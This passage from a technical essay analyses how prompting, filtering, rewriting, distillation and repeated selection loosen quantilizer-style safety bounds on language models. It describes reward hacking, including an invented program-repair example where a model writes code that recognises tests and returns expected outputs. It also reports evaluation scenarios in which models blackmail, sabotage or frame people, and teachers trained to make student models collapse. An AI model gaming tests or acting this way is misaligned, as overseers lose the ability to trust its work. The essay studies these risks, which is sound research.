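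5. The researchers pair the original request with the rewrites and fine-tune a pretrained model on these pairs.

In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The first answer is to use an invented app, the critique is that hacking the wifi invades the neighbor's privacy, and the rewrite is advice not to do it.

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the provoking requests, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335. Four revised responses to each request make about 731,000 in total. To keep the new model useful, Bai and colleagues added about 271,000 unrevised answers that the RLHF model gave to ordinary requests from people. They did all the sampling at temperature 1.

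The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content. Harmlessness scores from a preference model trained on human judgments rose with each further rewrite, while helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues advise some caution about these results, because preference models become less reliable at high scores. They also found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well without the critique, so a critique is weak evidence of why the model rewrote a response the way it did.

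In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpfulness-trained RLHF model, but more harmful than a model that had learned from human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. The researchers started with a pretrained model, but fine-tuned it on rewritten responses from the helpfulness-trained model. Two selection steps, the reward training and the rewriting, therefore separate the fine-tuned model from its human-derived ancestor.

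A score based on written principles can also have exploitable flaws, like any other score. In a second stage, Bai and colleagues used a model's judgments under similar principles to train a reward model. Models trained on that reward for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. A quantilizer that scores responses using a judge with the same principles may rank such replies very highly.

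### Principles before the answer

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) designed Self-Align, described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, to work without any reward-trained model. They put the principles in the prompt so that the model could take them into account while writing its first answer.

The model was a pretrained LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. Its prompt contained 16 principles and five worked examples, about 1,800 tokens in total. In each example, the assistant first notes which principles apply and then answers. For a question about the US president in 2025, for instance, it notes the principle about dated knowledge, because the model's knowledge ends in 2021. LLaMA also wrote the instructions, using Self-Instruct and an extension aimed at 20 types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those requiring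 legal expertise.

This gave 366,718 prompts. After discarding low-quality responses, Sun and colleagues had 258,878 pairs, and they fine-tuned the original LLaMA on them with the principles, examples and notes removed. This technique, called context distillation, teaches the model to respond as if the missing prompt were there. The fine-tuned model chose the more harmless of two answers 91% of the time, up from 71%, and did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model with the full prompt. Its answers were rather terse, so the researchers prompted it to give longer ones and trained the original model again on 358,777 of those. This made the answers more complete but slightly lowered some benchmark scores.

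This data was generated by LLaMA, a human-derived model, as Self-Instruct's data was by GPT-3. A prompt and a filter shaped LLaMA's output, but reward training did not. Sun and colleagues report that the resulting model still sometimes made things up, in violation of its principles.

### What developers do in 2026

Developers still use the same methods, usually several at a time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic makes a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude, the company's model, drafts and improves a user's request, then answers it under a prompt that encourages responses in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrites the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. For a different dataset, the researchers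 prompted a pretrained model to write stories about AIs that follow the constitution, so the stories depend on far fewer earlier rounds of training and revision than the advice does.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines prompting with filtering. Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions to which a constitution applies, and gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its instructions. A filter keeps the cases where both the answer and its reasoning are consistent with the constitution, and the training examples omit the constitution. The method resembles Self-Align, except that it uses separate models to write the questions and answers, and both are optimized.

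Other papers train on revised responses. *Reflect* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-4.1-Mini on only 1,664 responses revised under a constitution. *Thomson* (2026) has three open-source models rewrite a base model's answers to follow a constitution, while human experts revise other answers by hand. It then trains with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the revised answer relative to the original. Supervised fine-tuning would aim to reproduce the distribution of the revised answers, but preference optimization can move the model past that distribution, so the data is a less reliable guide to the resulting model.

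*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) moves the revision inside the model's reasoning. The model writes a draft, checks it against each principle and revises it in a single generation. It learns this first from examples produced by explicit prompting, then by reinforcement learning. Each training prompt includes a random set of principles from a large human-supplied pool, so the model can't simply memorize one set. If this model is the base distribution, every sample already includes a rewriting step.

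### What a prompt can do to the probabilities

These methods change a model's output by prompting, filtering and rewriting, and the cap on the probability ratio is very different for each. The prompt figures in this table are based on the generous assumption that every token had a probability of one half.

| Step | How many times as likely a response can become |
| --- | --- |
| Self-Align's filter, which kept 70.6% | 1.4 |
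| Backtranslation, keeping scores of 4 and up (38.8%) | 2.6 |
| Backtranslation, keeping scores of 4.5 and up (8.3%) | 12 |
| A 40-token prompt | about 10¹² |
| Self-Align's 1,800-token prompt | about 10⁵⁴² |
| A rewrite | no limit |

A prompt conditions the model on some text, as asking for an unusual author does, so the same bound applies, with the prompt's probability in place of the author's share. For a fixed question, let M(y) be the probability that the model answers it with y, averaged over everything that could have come before the question, and let P(c) be the probability that the preceding text was exactly c. Then

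P(y|c) ≤ M(y)/P(c).

In a short online note, Carey draws the same conclusion about models such as GPT-3. Because they generate human-like text, one can treat a prompted model as a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. That likelihood is so small that any guarantee is very weak. With Self-Align's prompt, a response that the unprompted model would give once in the lifetime of the universe could in principle become routine.

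In practice the change is surely much smaller. Most of a long prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording, and a paraphrase would have nearly the same effect. A fairer estimate would add up the probabilities of all the prompts that lead to the same behavior, but nobody knows how to measure this total probability for a page of ethical principles.

A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a case where the share is known. If the training data labels each example with its reward, a user can ask the model for an output with a reward in the top 5%. If the model conditions correctly, it is a 0.05-quantilizer and the cap is 20.

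Context distillation removes the prompt but keeps its effect in the new model. Quantilizing the new model at q = 0.1 makes any output at most 10 times as likely as it is under that model, and the person doing this may not know that a prompt shaped the model. If the model that wrote the data was already optimized, the average M isn't a distribution over human text either.

### What a filter can do

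Filtering is much easier to bound, because a filter that keeps a share α of the base probability makes no response more than 1/α times as likely as it was. A quantilizer is itself a filter of this kind, with α = q.

The cap holds whatever criterion the filter uses, even if it applies that criterion badly. This is useful because model judges make many mistakes. Li and colleagues found that their rating model was not very precise at picking out the best examples, although training on its choices still helped. At worst, keeping 8.3% of the pairs makes a harmful pair 12 times as common as it was before filtering. Quantilizing a model that learned this filtered distribution perfectly, at q = 0.1, would raise the worst case to 120 times.

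These figures apply to instruction-response pairs taken together. For the responses to one instruction, the relevant α is the share kept for that instruction, which can be much smaller than the overall share. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of a dataset but only 1% of the answers to questions about drug doses. An answer about doses can then become 100 times as likely, even though the overall cap is 1.1. A developer who reports only the overall share omits this larger possible increase for individual instructions.

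A filter can only remove data. If the model writes no good answer to a question, the filter can only drop the question or keep a bad answer. This limits both the harm and the good that filtering can do.

### Why a rewrite has no such limit

Suppose a model answers questions about chest pain, and once in ten million answers it tells the user there is no need to see a doctor. A 0.1-quantilizer would give that advice at most once in a million answers. The developer then adds a rewriting step to make the answers more reassuring, and it turns a fifth of the cautious drafts into that advice. The advice is now 2 million times as likely as before. The 0.1-quantilizer could give it every time, because the limit on its probability is now above 1.

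A filter that kept a fifth of the drafts could have raised the rate to at most one in two million. Rewriting has no cap because the new probability of a response depends on what the reviser does to all the other drafts:

γ′(y) = Σ γ(d)·R(y|d),

where the sum runs over drafts d, and R(y|d) is the probability that the reviser turns d into y. Nothing in this formula ties γ′(y) to γ(y), which can be as small as you like.

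When the reviser is a language model, it samples from its own distribution, with the draft and the instructions as its prompt. Its output is therefore technically capped relative to its unprompted behavior, at 1 over the probability of the whole prompt, but this cap is as weak as those for other long prompts. It also doesn't connect the rewritten text to the distribution that the drafts came from, which is where any human track record would be.

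### When rewriting makes the base safer

The missing cap weakens one argument that the base is safe, namely that harm was rare in the ancestor and no later step could have made it common. The base may still be safe, because rewriting toward good principles may make harmful responses much rarer.

Whether it does depends on how good the drafts were. Let p be the share of harmful drafts, s the chance that a harmful draft is still harmful after the rewrite, and r the chance that the rewrite turns a harmless draft into a harmful one. The new harm rate is

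p′ = p·s + (1 − p)·r.

A reviser that fixes 95% of harmful drafts and makes one harmless draft in a thousand harmful has s = 0.05 and r = 0.001. If 20% of drafts are harmful, as could happen with provoking requests, revision lowers the harm rate to about 1.1%. A 0.1-quantilizer's harm rate, which had no useful limit before revision, is then at most 11%. But if only one draft in a million is harmful, the same reviser raises the harm rate to about one in a thousand, and the limit for the 0.1-quantilizer rises from one in 100,000 to 1%. Revision therefore helps when the model often writes harmful drafts, but when it very rarely does, nearly all the harm left after revision comes from the reviser's own mistakes.

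The best evidence that rewriting can help comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that offer the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned behavior |
| --- | --- |
| None of these | 22% |
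| Similar dilemmas, keeping only good behavior | 15% |
| The same, but written with ethical instructions in the prompt | about 3% |
| Advice to users, all steps | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the requests | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Training on filtered transcripts did little, even though the model behaved well in all of them, probably partly because filtering made each one only slightly more likely. If Claude misbehaved in 22% of its drafts and the filter removed those, no remaining transcript became more than 1.28 times as likely, so the model was learning from answers much like the ones it already gave. Training worked much better on transcripts generated with ethical instructions in the prompt, which contained more explicit reasoning about why the unethical option was wrong.

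Removing the final rewrite from the advice dataset eliminated almost all of its benefit, a 19-fold difference by the researchers' count. Claude Sonnet 4 also did the revising, so a model that misbehaves in a fifth of these scenarios can still be good at improving answers about them when it is given the constitution. The lack of a cap probably helped, because the reviser could produce many more of the kind of answer that Claude rarely gave by itself.

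The advice data is more convincing evidence than the dilemmas because it looks less like the test. In the advice data the user faces a dilemma, while in the test the AI does. Training on close copies of the test scenarios lowered the measured rate without a matching improvement in Anthropic's broader checks. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. The model trained on advice did better on the broader checks as well.

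The scenarios in the table are designed to tempt the model, which ordinary requests rarely do, so the table's rates don't apply to ordinary use. If they did, even a rate of 1% would make the bound vacuous at q = 0.01. For ordinary requests the important number is r, which the table doesn't measure. A developer could estimate r by rewriting a large sample of harmless drafts and checking the results. To show with 95% confidence that the reviser spoils fewer than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 rewrites and find no failures, and this would cover only the kinds of harm that the checker can recognize.

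## Responses and reasoning traces copied from optimized teachers

In the constitutional method, Anthropic revised the answers of a model it had trained itself, so it knew which rewards had shaped them. Many developers instead distill from another company's stronger model, training a student model on that teacher's responses. The teacher has usually had reward training already, but the student may have none. The student's training record then shows pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, as it would if people had written the answers.

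### Alpaca and its teacher

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) applied a simplified version of Self-Instruct to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. They showed it examples from Self-Instruct's 175 human-written seed tasks and had it write 52,000 new instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results in three hours, for under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times.

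The original GPT-3, which generated the Self-Instruct data, was trained only to predict text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that, according to OpenAI's public index of how it trained each model, text-davinci-003 was also trained with RLHF, using the PPO algorithm. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, gives the same account.

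The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, as saying that people rated the new model's answers higher although its basic abilities were no greater than those of the underlying model. If that is right, reward training mainly changed which of its possible answers the model gives, and Alpaca copied those choices.

Scale AI asked text-davinci-003 and its predecessor to summarize the openings of 60 Wikipedia articles, and the newer model wrote about 65% more. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for its predecessor. Scale AI found the extra text typically useful, so the added length isn't obviously a flaw. In early experiments on summarization, though, reward-trained models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labelers rated the results highly, possibly because the labelers were relying on simple heuristics.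 A student model trained on those summaries would learn to copy sentences too.

### How the reward reaches the student

Suppose reward training starts from a pretrained distribution γ₀ and maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from γ₀. The best possible teacher is then

T(y) = γ₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A student that fits the teacher's responses perfectly has S = T. Nobody computes r while training the student, but r still determines how far each response has moved from its pretrained probability. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the extra 0.5 came from a flaw in the reward model, the student has learned to exploit that flaw. Quantilizing the student adds its own factor:

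Q(y) ≤ S(y)/q = γ₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/(Z·q).

Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and 52,000 examples can't reproduce a teacher exactly. On requests unlike its data, Alpaca probably relies partly on what LLaMA learned in pretraining. The formula still shows why we can infer little about the student from the absence of a reward in its training.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 may be a real case of copying from optimized teachers. It tended to give the same few stock answers to open questions, and for months people on LessWrong blamed RLHF. OpenAI then explained that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Leike added that those outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, and that very few, if any, came from purely pretrained ones. One commenter suggested that if an RLHF model had written them, RLHF had shaped the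 behavior and fine-tuning had only "cloned" it. Another agreed but wanted experiments on known data, because outsiders couldn't find out how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

### How DeepSeek made its reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are the long worked solutions that a model writes before its final answer. The teacher models that write them are often trained on problems whose answers a program can check, so human taste plays a smaller part in their training. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes this process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and in the supplement to its journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

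1. DeepSeek trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The reward was for a correct final answer and for marking off the reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on a mathematics contest, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.
2. It collected thousands of the resulting model's correct, readable solutions, and had annotators and other models rewrite them in a conversational first person. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these and repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
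3. It sampled several solutions per question from this second model and kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples.
4. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other work, partly from the fine-tuning data of its chat model, DeepSeek-V3.
5. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the whole collection, with no reinforcement learning.

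The reinforcement learning compares solutions with one another. The model writes 16 solutions to a question, and each gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards)/(their standard deviation),

which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Counting only correctness, if 8 of the 16 are right, each of those has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9. The strongest push therefore goes to a solution that succeeds where the others fail, whether it succeeded by insight or by a shortcut.

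A KL penalty does little to hold this model near human text. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of the first run. It did this because it expected long training to take the model far from where it began and wanted to leave the model room to explore.

The final collection has 804,745 examples:

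| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| Science and related subjects | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

General requests make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because the mathematics and code solutions are so long. So if every token counts equally in training, the student models are trained mostly on problems with a checkable answer.

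The model in step 3 wrote most of the reasoning traces used to train the six students, although people usually say the students learned from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning the pretrained model on the same collection and then running another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward for harmlessness came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The traces were written before that round, so the students did not get the benefit of it, and safety tests of R1 don't establish that a student is safe.

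### What the filter checked

For most mathematics, a rule-based program compared the final answer with a reference answer. Where the program couldn't check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 judged the response against the reference, and the sample prompt included an instruction to consider the reasoning too. DeepSeek also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. Annotators checked the outputs when DeepSeek-V3 had written reasoning for general requests.

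A final-answer check doesn't test whether the steps support the answer, so a trace can pass with two mistakes that cancel out or with a guess. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used science questions with four to eight options, and a model that guesses at random on a four-option question earns the reward a quarter of the time. If a developer filters these guesses by final answer, the reasoning in the remaining traces didn't lead to the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

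DeepSeek checked code more strictly. For 7,655 contest problems, it had an older model write programs that generate test cases. It discarded tests that known correct submissions failed, then selected the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. The tests are therefore good at catching the mistakes in those submissions, which presumably came mostly from human contestants, but a model trained against tests may find ways to pass that no contestant tried.

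DeepSeek preferred rules to a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because, when it used its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. Rules are harder to game, but they don't detect harmful content in a correct answer.

### Selection before the student exists

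Consider a task in which a model must repair a program and has access to the tests. (DeepSeek's training questions included 8,000 bug-fixing problems that came with unit tests.) The model can repair the fault, try and fail, or write code that recognizes the tests and returns the outputs they expect. The last option passes every test and leaves the program broken. The probabilities here are invented:

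| Response | Pretrained model | Teacher after reward training | Student after the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the fault | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Tries and fails | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Returns the expected outputs | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Reward training makes the shortcut 20 times as likely, raising its share of the teacher's responses from 1% to 20%, because it always passes. The filter keeps only the 80% of responses that pass, which raises the shortcut's share to 25%. A student that fits the remaining data perfectly takes the shortcut at the same rate, even without any reward or attempt to pick its best output.

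If a 0.1-quantilizer scores responses by the number of tests passed and breaks ties by running speed, the shortcut ranks first. The quantilizer then takes the shortcut 10% of the time with the pretrained model as its base, but every time with the student as its base, because the shortcut makes up more than a tenth of the student's responses.

In this example, the student's ordinary output is a quarter shortcuts and three quarters repairs, the same distribution that a 0.04-quantilizer of the pretrained model would produce. Quantilizing the student at 0.1 is therefore equivalent to quantilizing the pretrained model at 0.004. This makes the shortcut 100 times as likely as it was in ordinary text, though the designer, having chosen 0.1, may think that no response can become more than 10 times as likely.

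The developer could have filtered out the shortcuts by running each repair on tests that the teacher never saw, which only real repairs would have passed. DeepSeek used hidden tests for its contest problems, which makes this shortcut difficult there. Distillation can therefore remove a teacher's bad habits instead of passing them on, but only those that the filter can detect.

### A teacher's probabilities as a guide to quality

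In a base distribution of human actions, a common action is at least one that many people have taken and lived with. A high probability under a teacher model is not evidence that anyone has done so, and it can be a poor guide even to whether an answer is correct.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had small Gemma and Qwen models write 16 answers to each question, then measured the probability that larger teacher models of the same family assigned to those answers, relative to the small model's own probabilities. On questions with a checkable answer, the Gemma teachers ranked a wrong answer above a right one for 22% to 39% of prompts, depending on the task, and the Qwen teachers did so for 32% to 66%. The highest rates were for Qwen on SuperGPQA, a hard test of specialist knowledge, where they rose with teacher size from 60% at 8 billion parameters to 62%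 at 14 billion and 66% at 32 billion. On a test of common sense, larger Qwen teachers did slightly better.

The measure adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so it depends on length as well as correctness. The small models also wrote all the answers, and a teacher might rank its own answers more sensibly. The results still count against using teacher probability as a substitute for checking. A developer who keeps the teacher's most probable traces could, on some subjects, keep more wrong traces than right ones.

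### Learning in another model's style

Copying a stronger model can also make a student worse at tasks that don't appear in the data. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to the Alpaca instructions, which are mostly everyday requests. The students did about as well as before on a multiple-choice knowledge test and at following instructions, but some did much worse at mathematics that requires long reasoning. Removing the mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

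Qwen models also got worse after learning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models, so a weak teacher can't fully explain the decline. The researchers tentatively concluded that the student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning, which it has never practiced. The student's reward training had taught it to solve problems in its own style.

Several results fit this account. A small amount of further training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its ability, although those answers had nothing to do with mathematics. Starting its solution with a few lines the student wrote before this training also helped. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher did much less damage than chat answers, even though they were harder for the student to predict. Training a model on answers it had written in the voice of a pirate hardly hurt its reasoning, so odd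 wording alone doesn't cause the problem.

DeepSeek's students, by contrast, did better at reasoning than the standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The training data probably explains the different results, since DeepSeek's students learned the new style from 600,000 worked solutions and the Alpaca answers contain almost none.

For a quantilizer, the finding means that inspecting the fine-tuning data isn't enough. A dataset of harmless recipes and emails can change how a model works through a dosage calculation or a financial plan. The base's expected cost on such tasks has to come from tests of the finished student. (How far a student's errors depend on its differences from the teacher is a separate problem.)

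### Teachers that nobody has named

To use the formula for the teacher, a designer needs to know r, or at least what kind of reward it was, but often can't find out. The confusion over text-davinci-002 lasted for months even though one company had trained the model and many people were studying it closely.

Developers also have a reason not to disclose which teacher model they used. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. A company that ignored such terms would probably not name the teacher in its documentation.

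Sometimes even the developer doesn't know how much of a base model's training data came from an optimized teacher. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. So even a model that looks like the human-derived ancestor may have learned from an optimized teacher, in an unknown proportion. A commenter under LessWrong's post *Alpaca* had already worried about "synthetic datasets that drift away from humanity" replacing the human text used in pretraining, and DeepSeek's case shows that this can begin unintentionally.

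An unknown teacher might even have been trained to harm the students that learn from it. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned teachers with a reward that combined task performance, closeness to the original teacher, and distance from a model resembling the intended student. The resulting teachers still performed well, but students that learned from them collapsed. When the researchers reversed the sign of the distance term, students learned better than with standard methods. Good answers from a teacher therefore don't guarantee that a student can safely learn from them.

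### When the teacher is safer than people

An optimized teacher may still be a better source than the average human writer. Reward training usually aims to make answers more helpful and less harmful, and human text contains plenty of bad advice. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers rated a reward-trained model's summaries of news articles above human-written reference summaries, even after adjusting for length. The model had received feedback only on summaries of Reddit posts, so what it learned carried over to news. The comparison measured quality, not safety, but there is no obvious reason the same method couldn't reduce harms that raters recognize.

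Suppose human writers give a dangerous answer to a question about medication once in 200 times, and a careful teacher does so once in 20,000. A 0.01-quantilizer would then give a dangerous answer at most 50% of the time if its base is human text, and at most 0.5% of the time if its base is a student that copies the teacher perfectly.

The advantage applies only to harms that the raters could see. If raters like answers with references but can't tell invented references from real ones, reward training could raise the rate of invented references from one answer in 1,000 to one in 50. The same quantilizer's limit on such answers would then go from 10% to no limit. A teacher can be much safer than people on one kind of harm and much worse on another, and a single average safety score would hide this.

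The student also needs the teacher's caution, which it may not inherit. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. It also produced toxic text and stereotypes, and they judged it not ready for general use. Its training data was mainly ordinary tasks, so it probably had few refusals to copy.

A designer who wants safer answers than people give doesn't necessarily need a reward-trained teacher either. Sun and colleagues point out that students like Alpaca depend indirectly on the extensive human supervision used to train their teachers. They trained their own model on answers that a pretrained LLaMA wrote guided by 16 principles, and it outscored both text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on several benchmarks. But its base model was about nine times the size of Alpaca's, so the comparison with Alpaca doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

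## How selection compounds across model generations

In the program-repair example, reward training and filtering together acted like a quantilizer at q = 0.04, and quantilizing the student at 0.1 brought the combined q to 0.004. Such factors multiply in the same way across any number of model generations.

### Multiplying the bounds

Let γ₀ be the distribution of human behavior. A developer quantilizes it at q₁ and trains a model that copies the result exactly, which gives a new base γ₁. Quantilizing γ₁ at q₂ and copying again gives γ₂, and so on. The ratio bound holds at every step, so

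γ₂(a) ≤ γ₁(a)/q₂ ≤ γ₀(a)/(q₁q₂),

and after t rounds

γₜ(a) ≤ γ₀(a)/(q₁q₂⋯qₜ).

Multiplying by each action's cost and summing over actions, as before, shows that the last model's expected cost is at most 1/(q₁q₂⋯qₜ) times the human's. This composition rule requires each student to copy its source exactly, because an imperfect copy can do things its source never did.

Suppose one human action in a million is harmful. Three generations of models each learn from the top tenth of the previous generation's outputs, and a user then quantilizes the third model at q = 0.01.

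| Stage | q | Total factor | Limit on the harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human behavior | | 1 | 0.0001% |
| First model | 0.1 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Second model | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Third model | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Final quantilizer | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |

If a user assumed that the third model was as safe as people are, they would expect a limit of 0.01%, which is a thousand times too low. One more generation at q = 0.1 would raise the bound to 100%, where it rules out nothing. A low human harm rate therefore allows only a limited amount of selection across all generations. If the rate is one in a million, the bound is informative only while the combined selection factor is below a million.

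### When the harm rate reaches the limit

If every round uses the same ranking, the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. The four rounds in the table are then equivalent to a single quantilizer of human behavior at q = 0.00001. If the harmful actions also score highest, the final harm rate is exactly 10%.

If a score is unrelated to harm, the top tenth contains the same share of harmful actions as the whole, so the harm rate stays at one in a million through all four rounds. The limit is still 10% because the composition rule has to allow for the worst-case score.

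Changing the score between rounds helps if the scores have different flaws. Suppose all the harmful actions fall in the top tenth by one score but are spread evenly across the other score's range. Keeping the top tenth by each score in turn then multiplies the harm rate by 10 rather than 100. But two reward models trained on similar human ratings probably share many flaws, so a developer can't assume that switching between them gives this much protection.

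A safety check in each round can offset the growth. If harmful outputs are rare and top-scoring, and the check removes a share d of them before selection, each round multiplies the harm rate by (1 − d)/q. At q = 0.1, the check has to catch more than 90% of harmful outputs to keep the rate from rising.

The share of harmful outputs that a check catches is likely to fall over time, because each model generation learns from what the check missed in the last one. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the check detects 99% of these every time and never detects the rest. The first round removes everything detectable, leaving one harmful output in 100 million. If that remainder grows tenfold per round, it reaches one in 100,000 after three more rounds, and the check still flags nothing.

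### Best-of-n, repeated

Best-of-n has a cap of n, and these caps multiply too. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have picked. They point out that best-of-n sampling from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² sampling from the original, and that M rounds amount to best-of-nᴹ. Their practical method therefore keeps n small, for instance at 2, and repeats the process. If each round reproduced the best-of-2 distribution exactly, 20 rounds would amount to best-of-1,048,576, with only two responses compared at a time.

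If harmful responses have a total base probability p and outscore everything else, best-of-n returns a harmful response whenever any of the n draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Beirami and colleagues use the same expression as an upper bound on the probability of any single response under best-of-n. If p is one in a million, the 20 rounds raise the harm rate to about 65%.

Some newer methods select during both training and deployment. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes keeping best-of-n in the deployed system and training the model for it, so that the model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones. The cap of n then applies relative to the trained model, whose harm rate has to be measured again because the score used to select its responses has already shaped it.

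### KL penalties and KL budgets

An ideal KL-penalized model multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base, which is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. So

P(y)/γ(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

This bounds the ratio, but often too loosely to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most about a 2.2% chance after selection. With β = 0.05, the cap is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the bound on the same harm's probability exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

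These factors also multiply when training is repeated. If a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model and trains again on the same reward, the outcome is the same as a single run with half the penalty weight β. DeepSeek replaced its reference model about 25 times in one run. If each round of training between replacements had reached its optimum, the effective penalty weight would have been about a twenty-fifth of the stated one.

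Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is itself the optimum of a KL-penalized problem with β = 1/(n − 1). Apart from a correction for repeated draws, the reward in that problem is the logarithm of the share of base responses that score no higher than the given response. The cap for best-of-n is so much lower because a reward based on rank can't place one response far above the rest, however extreme its raw score. They conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to flaws in the reward model.

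Developers often report only a model's KL divergence from its starting point, which is less informative than β and the reward range. The table compares three ways of moving 5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from a base that does something harmful once in a million draws.

| Method | Largest factor | Highest possible harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.0067 | 148 | 0.015% |
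| Best-of-403 | 403 | 0.04% |
| Any distribution within 5 nats | about 411,000 for this harm | 41% |

To get the last row, let x be the new harm rate. The cheapest way to reach it, in KL divergence, is to leave the relative probabilities within the harmful and harmless groups alone, and this costs

x·log(x/p) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

When p is one in a million, the expression equals 5 at x ≈ 0.41. KL-penalized training would produce exactly this distribution if the reward were 1 for the harmful responses and 0 for all others, and β were about 0.074.

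KL budgets also don't add up across generations. A budget of 1 nat can let the probability of a harm rise from one in a million to 9.5%, and a second generation with the same budget can raise it to 68%. The model is then almost 9 nats from the original. The logarithms of ratio caps do add up, so a developer who wants to limit the total change across a lineage should record those.

For agents that act over many steps, even the ideal KL-penalized policy can lack a ratio bound. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) shows that the ratio can be unbounded if an episode's length is random, and proves a weaker guarantee to replace it. For any event E,

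P_ref(E) ≥ e^(−2.75H/β) · P*(E)^(1 + 6H/β),

where P_ref is the reference policy, P* the optimum and H the effective length of an episode. Even at H/β = 1, this lets a one-in-a-million event reach about 21%. In a single decision with a reward range equal to β, it could reach no more than three in a million.

### Retraining on what people pick

Selection also happens when nobody intends to train a model. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged pictures. A picture can therefore be up to four times as common in JourneyDB as in Midjourney's output, though a developer who trains on the dataset may think of it as a plain sample of that output.

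Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens if this continues for many generations. In each round of their model:

1. The current model generates K outputs.
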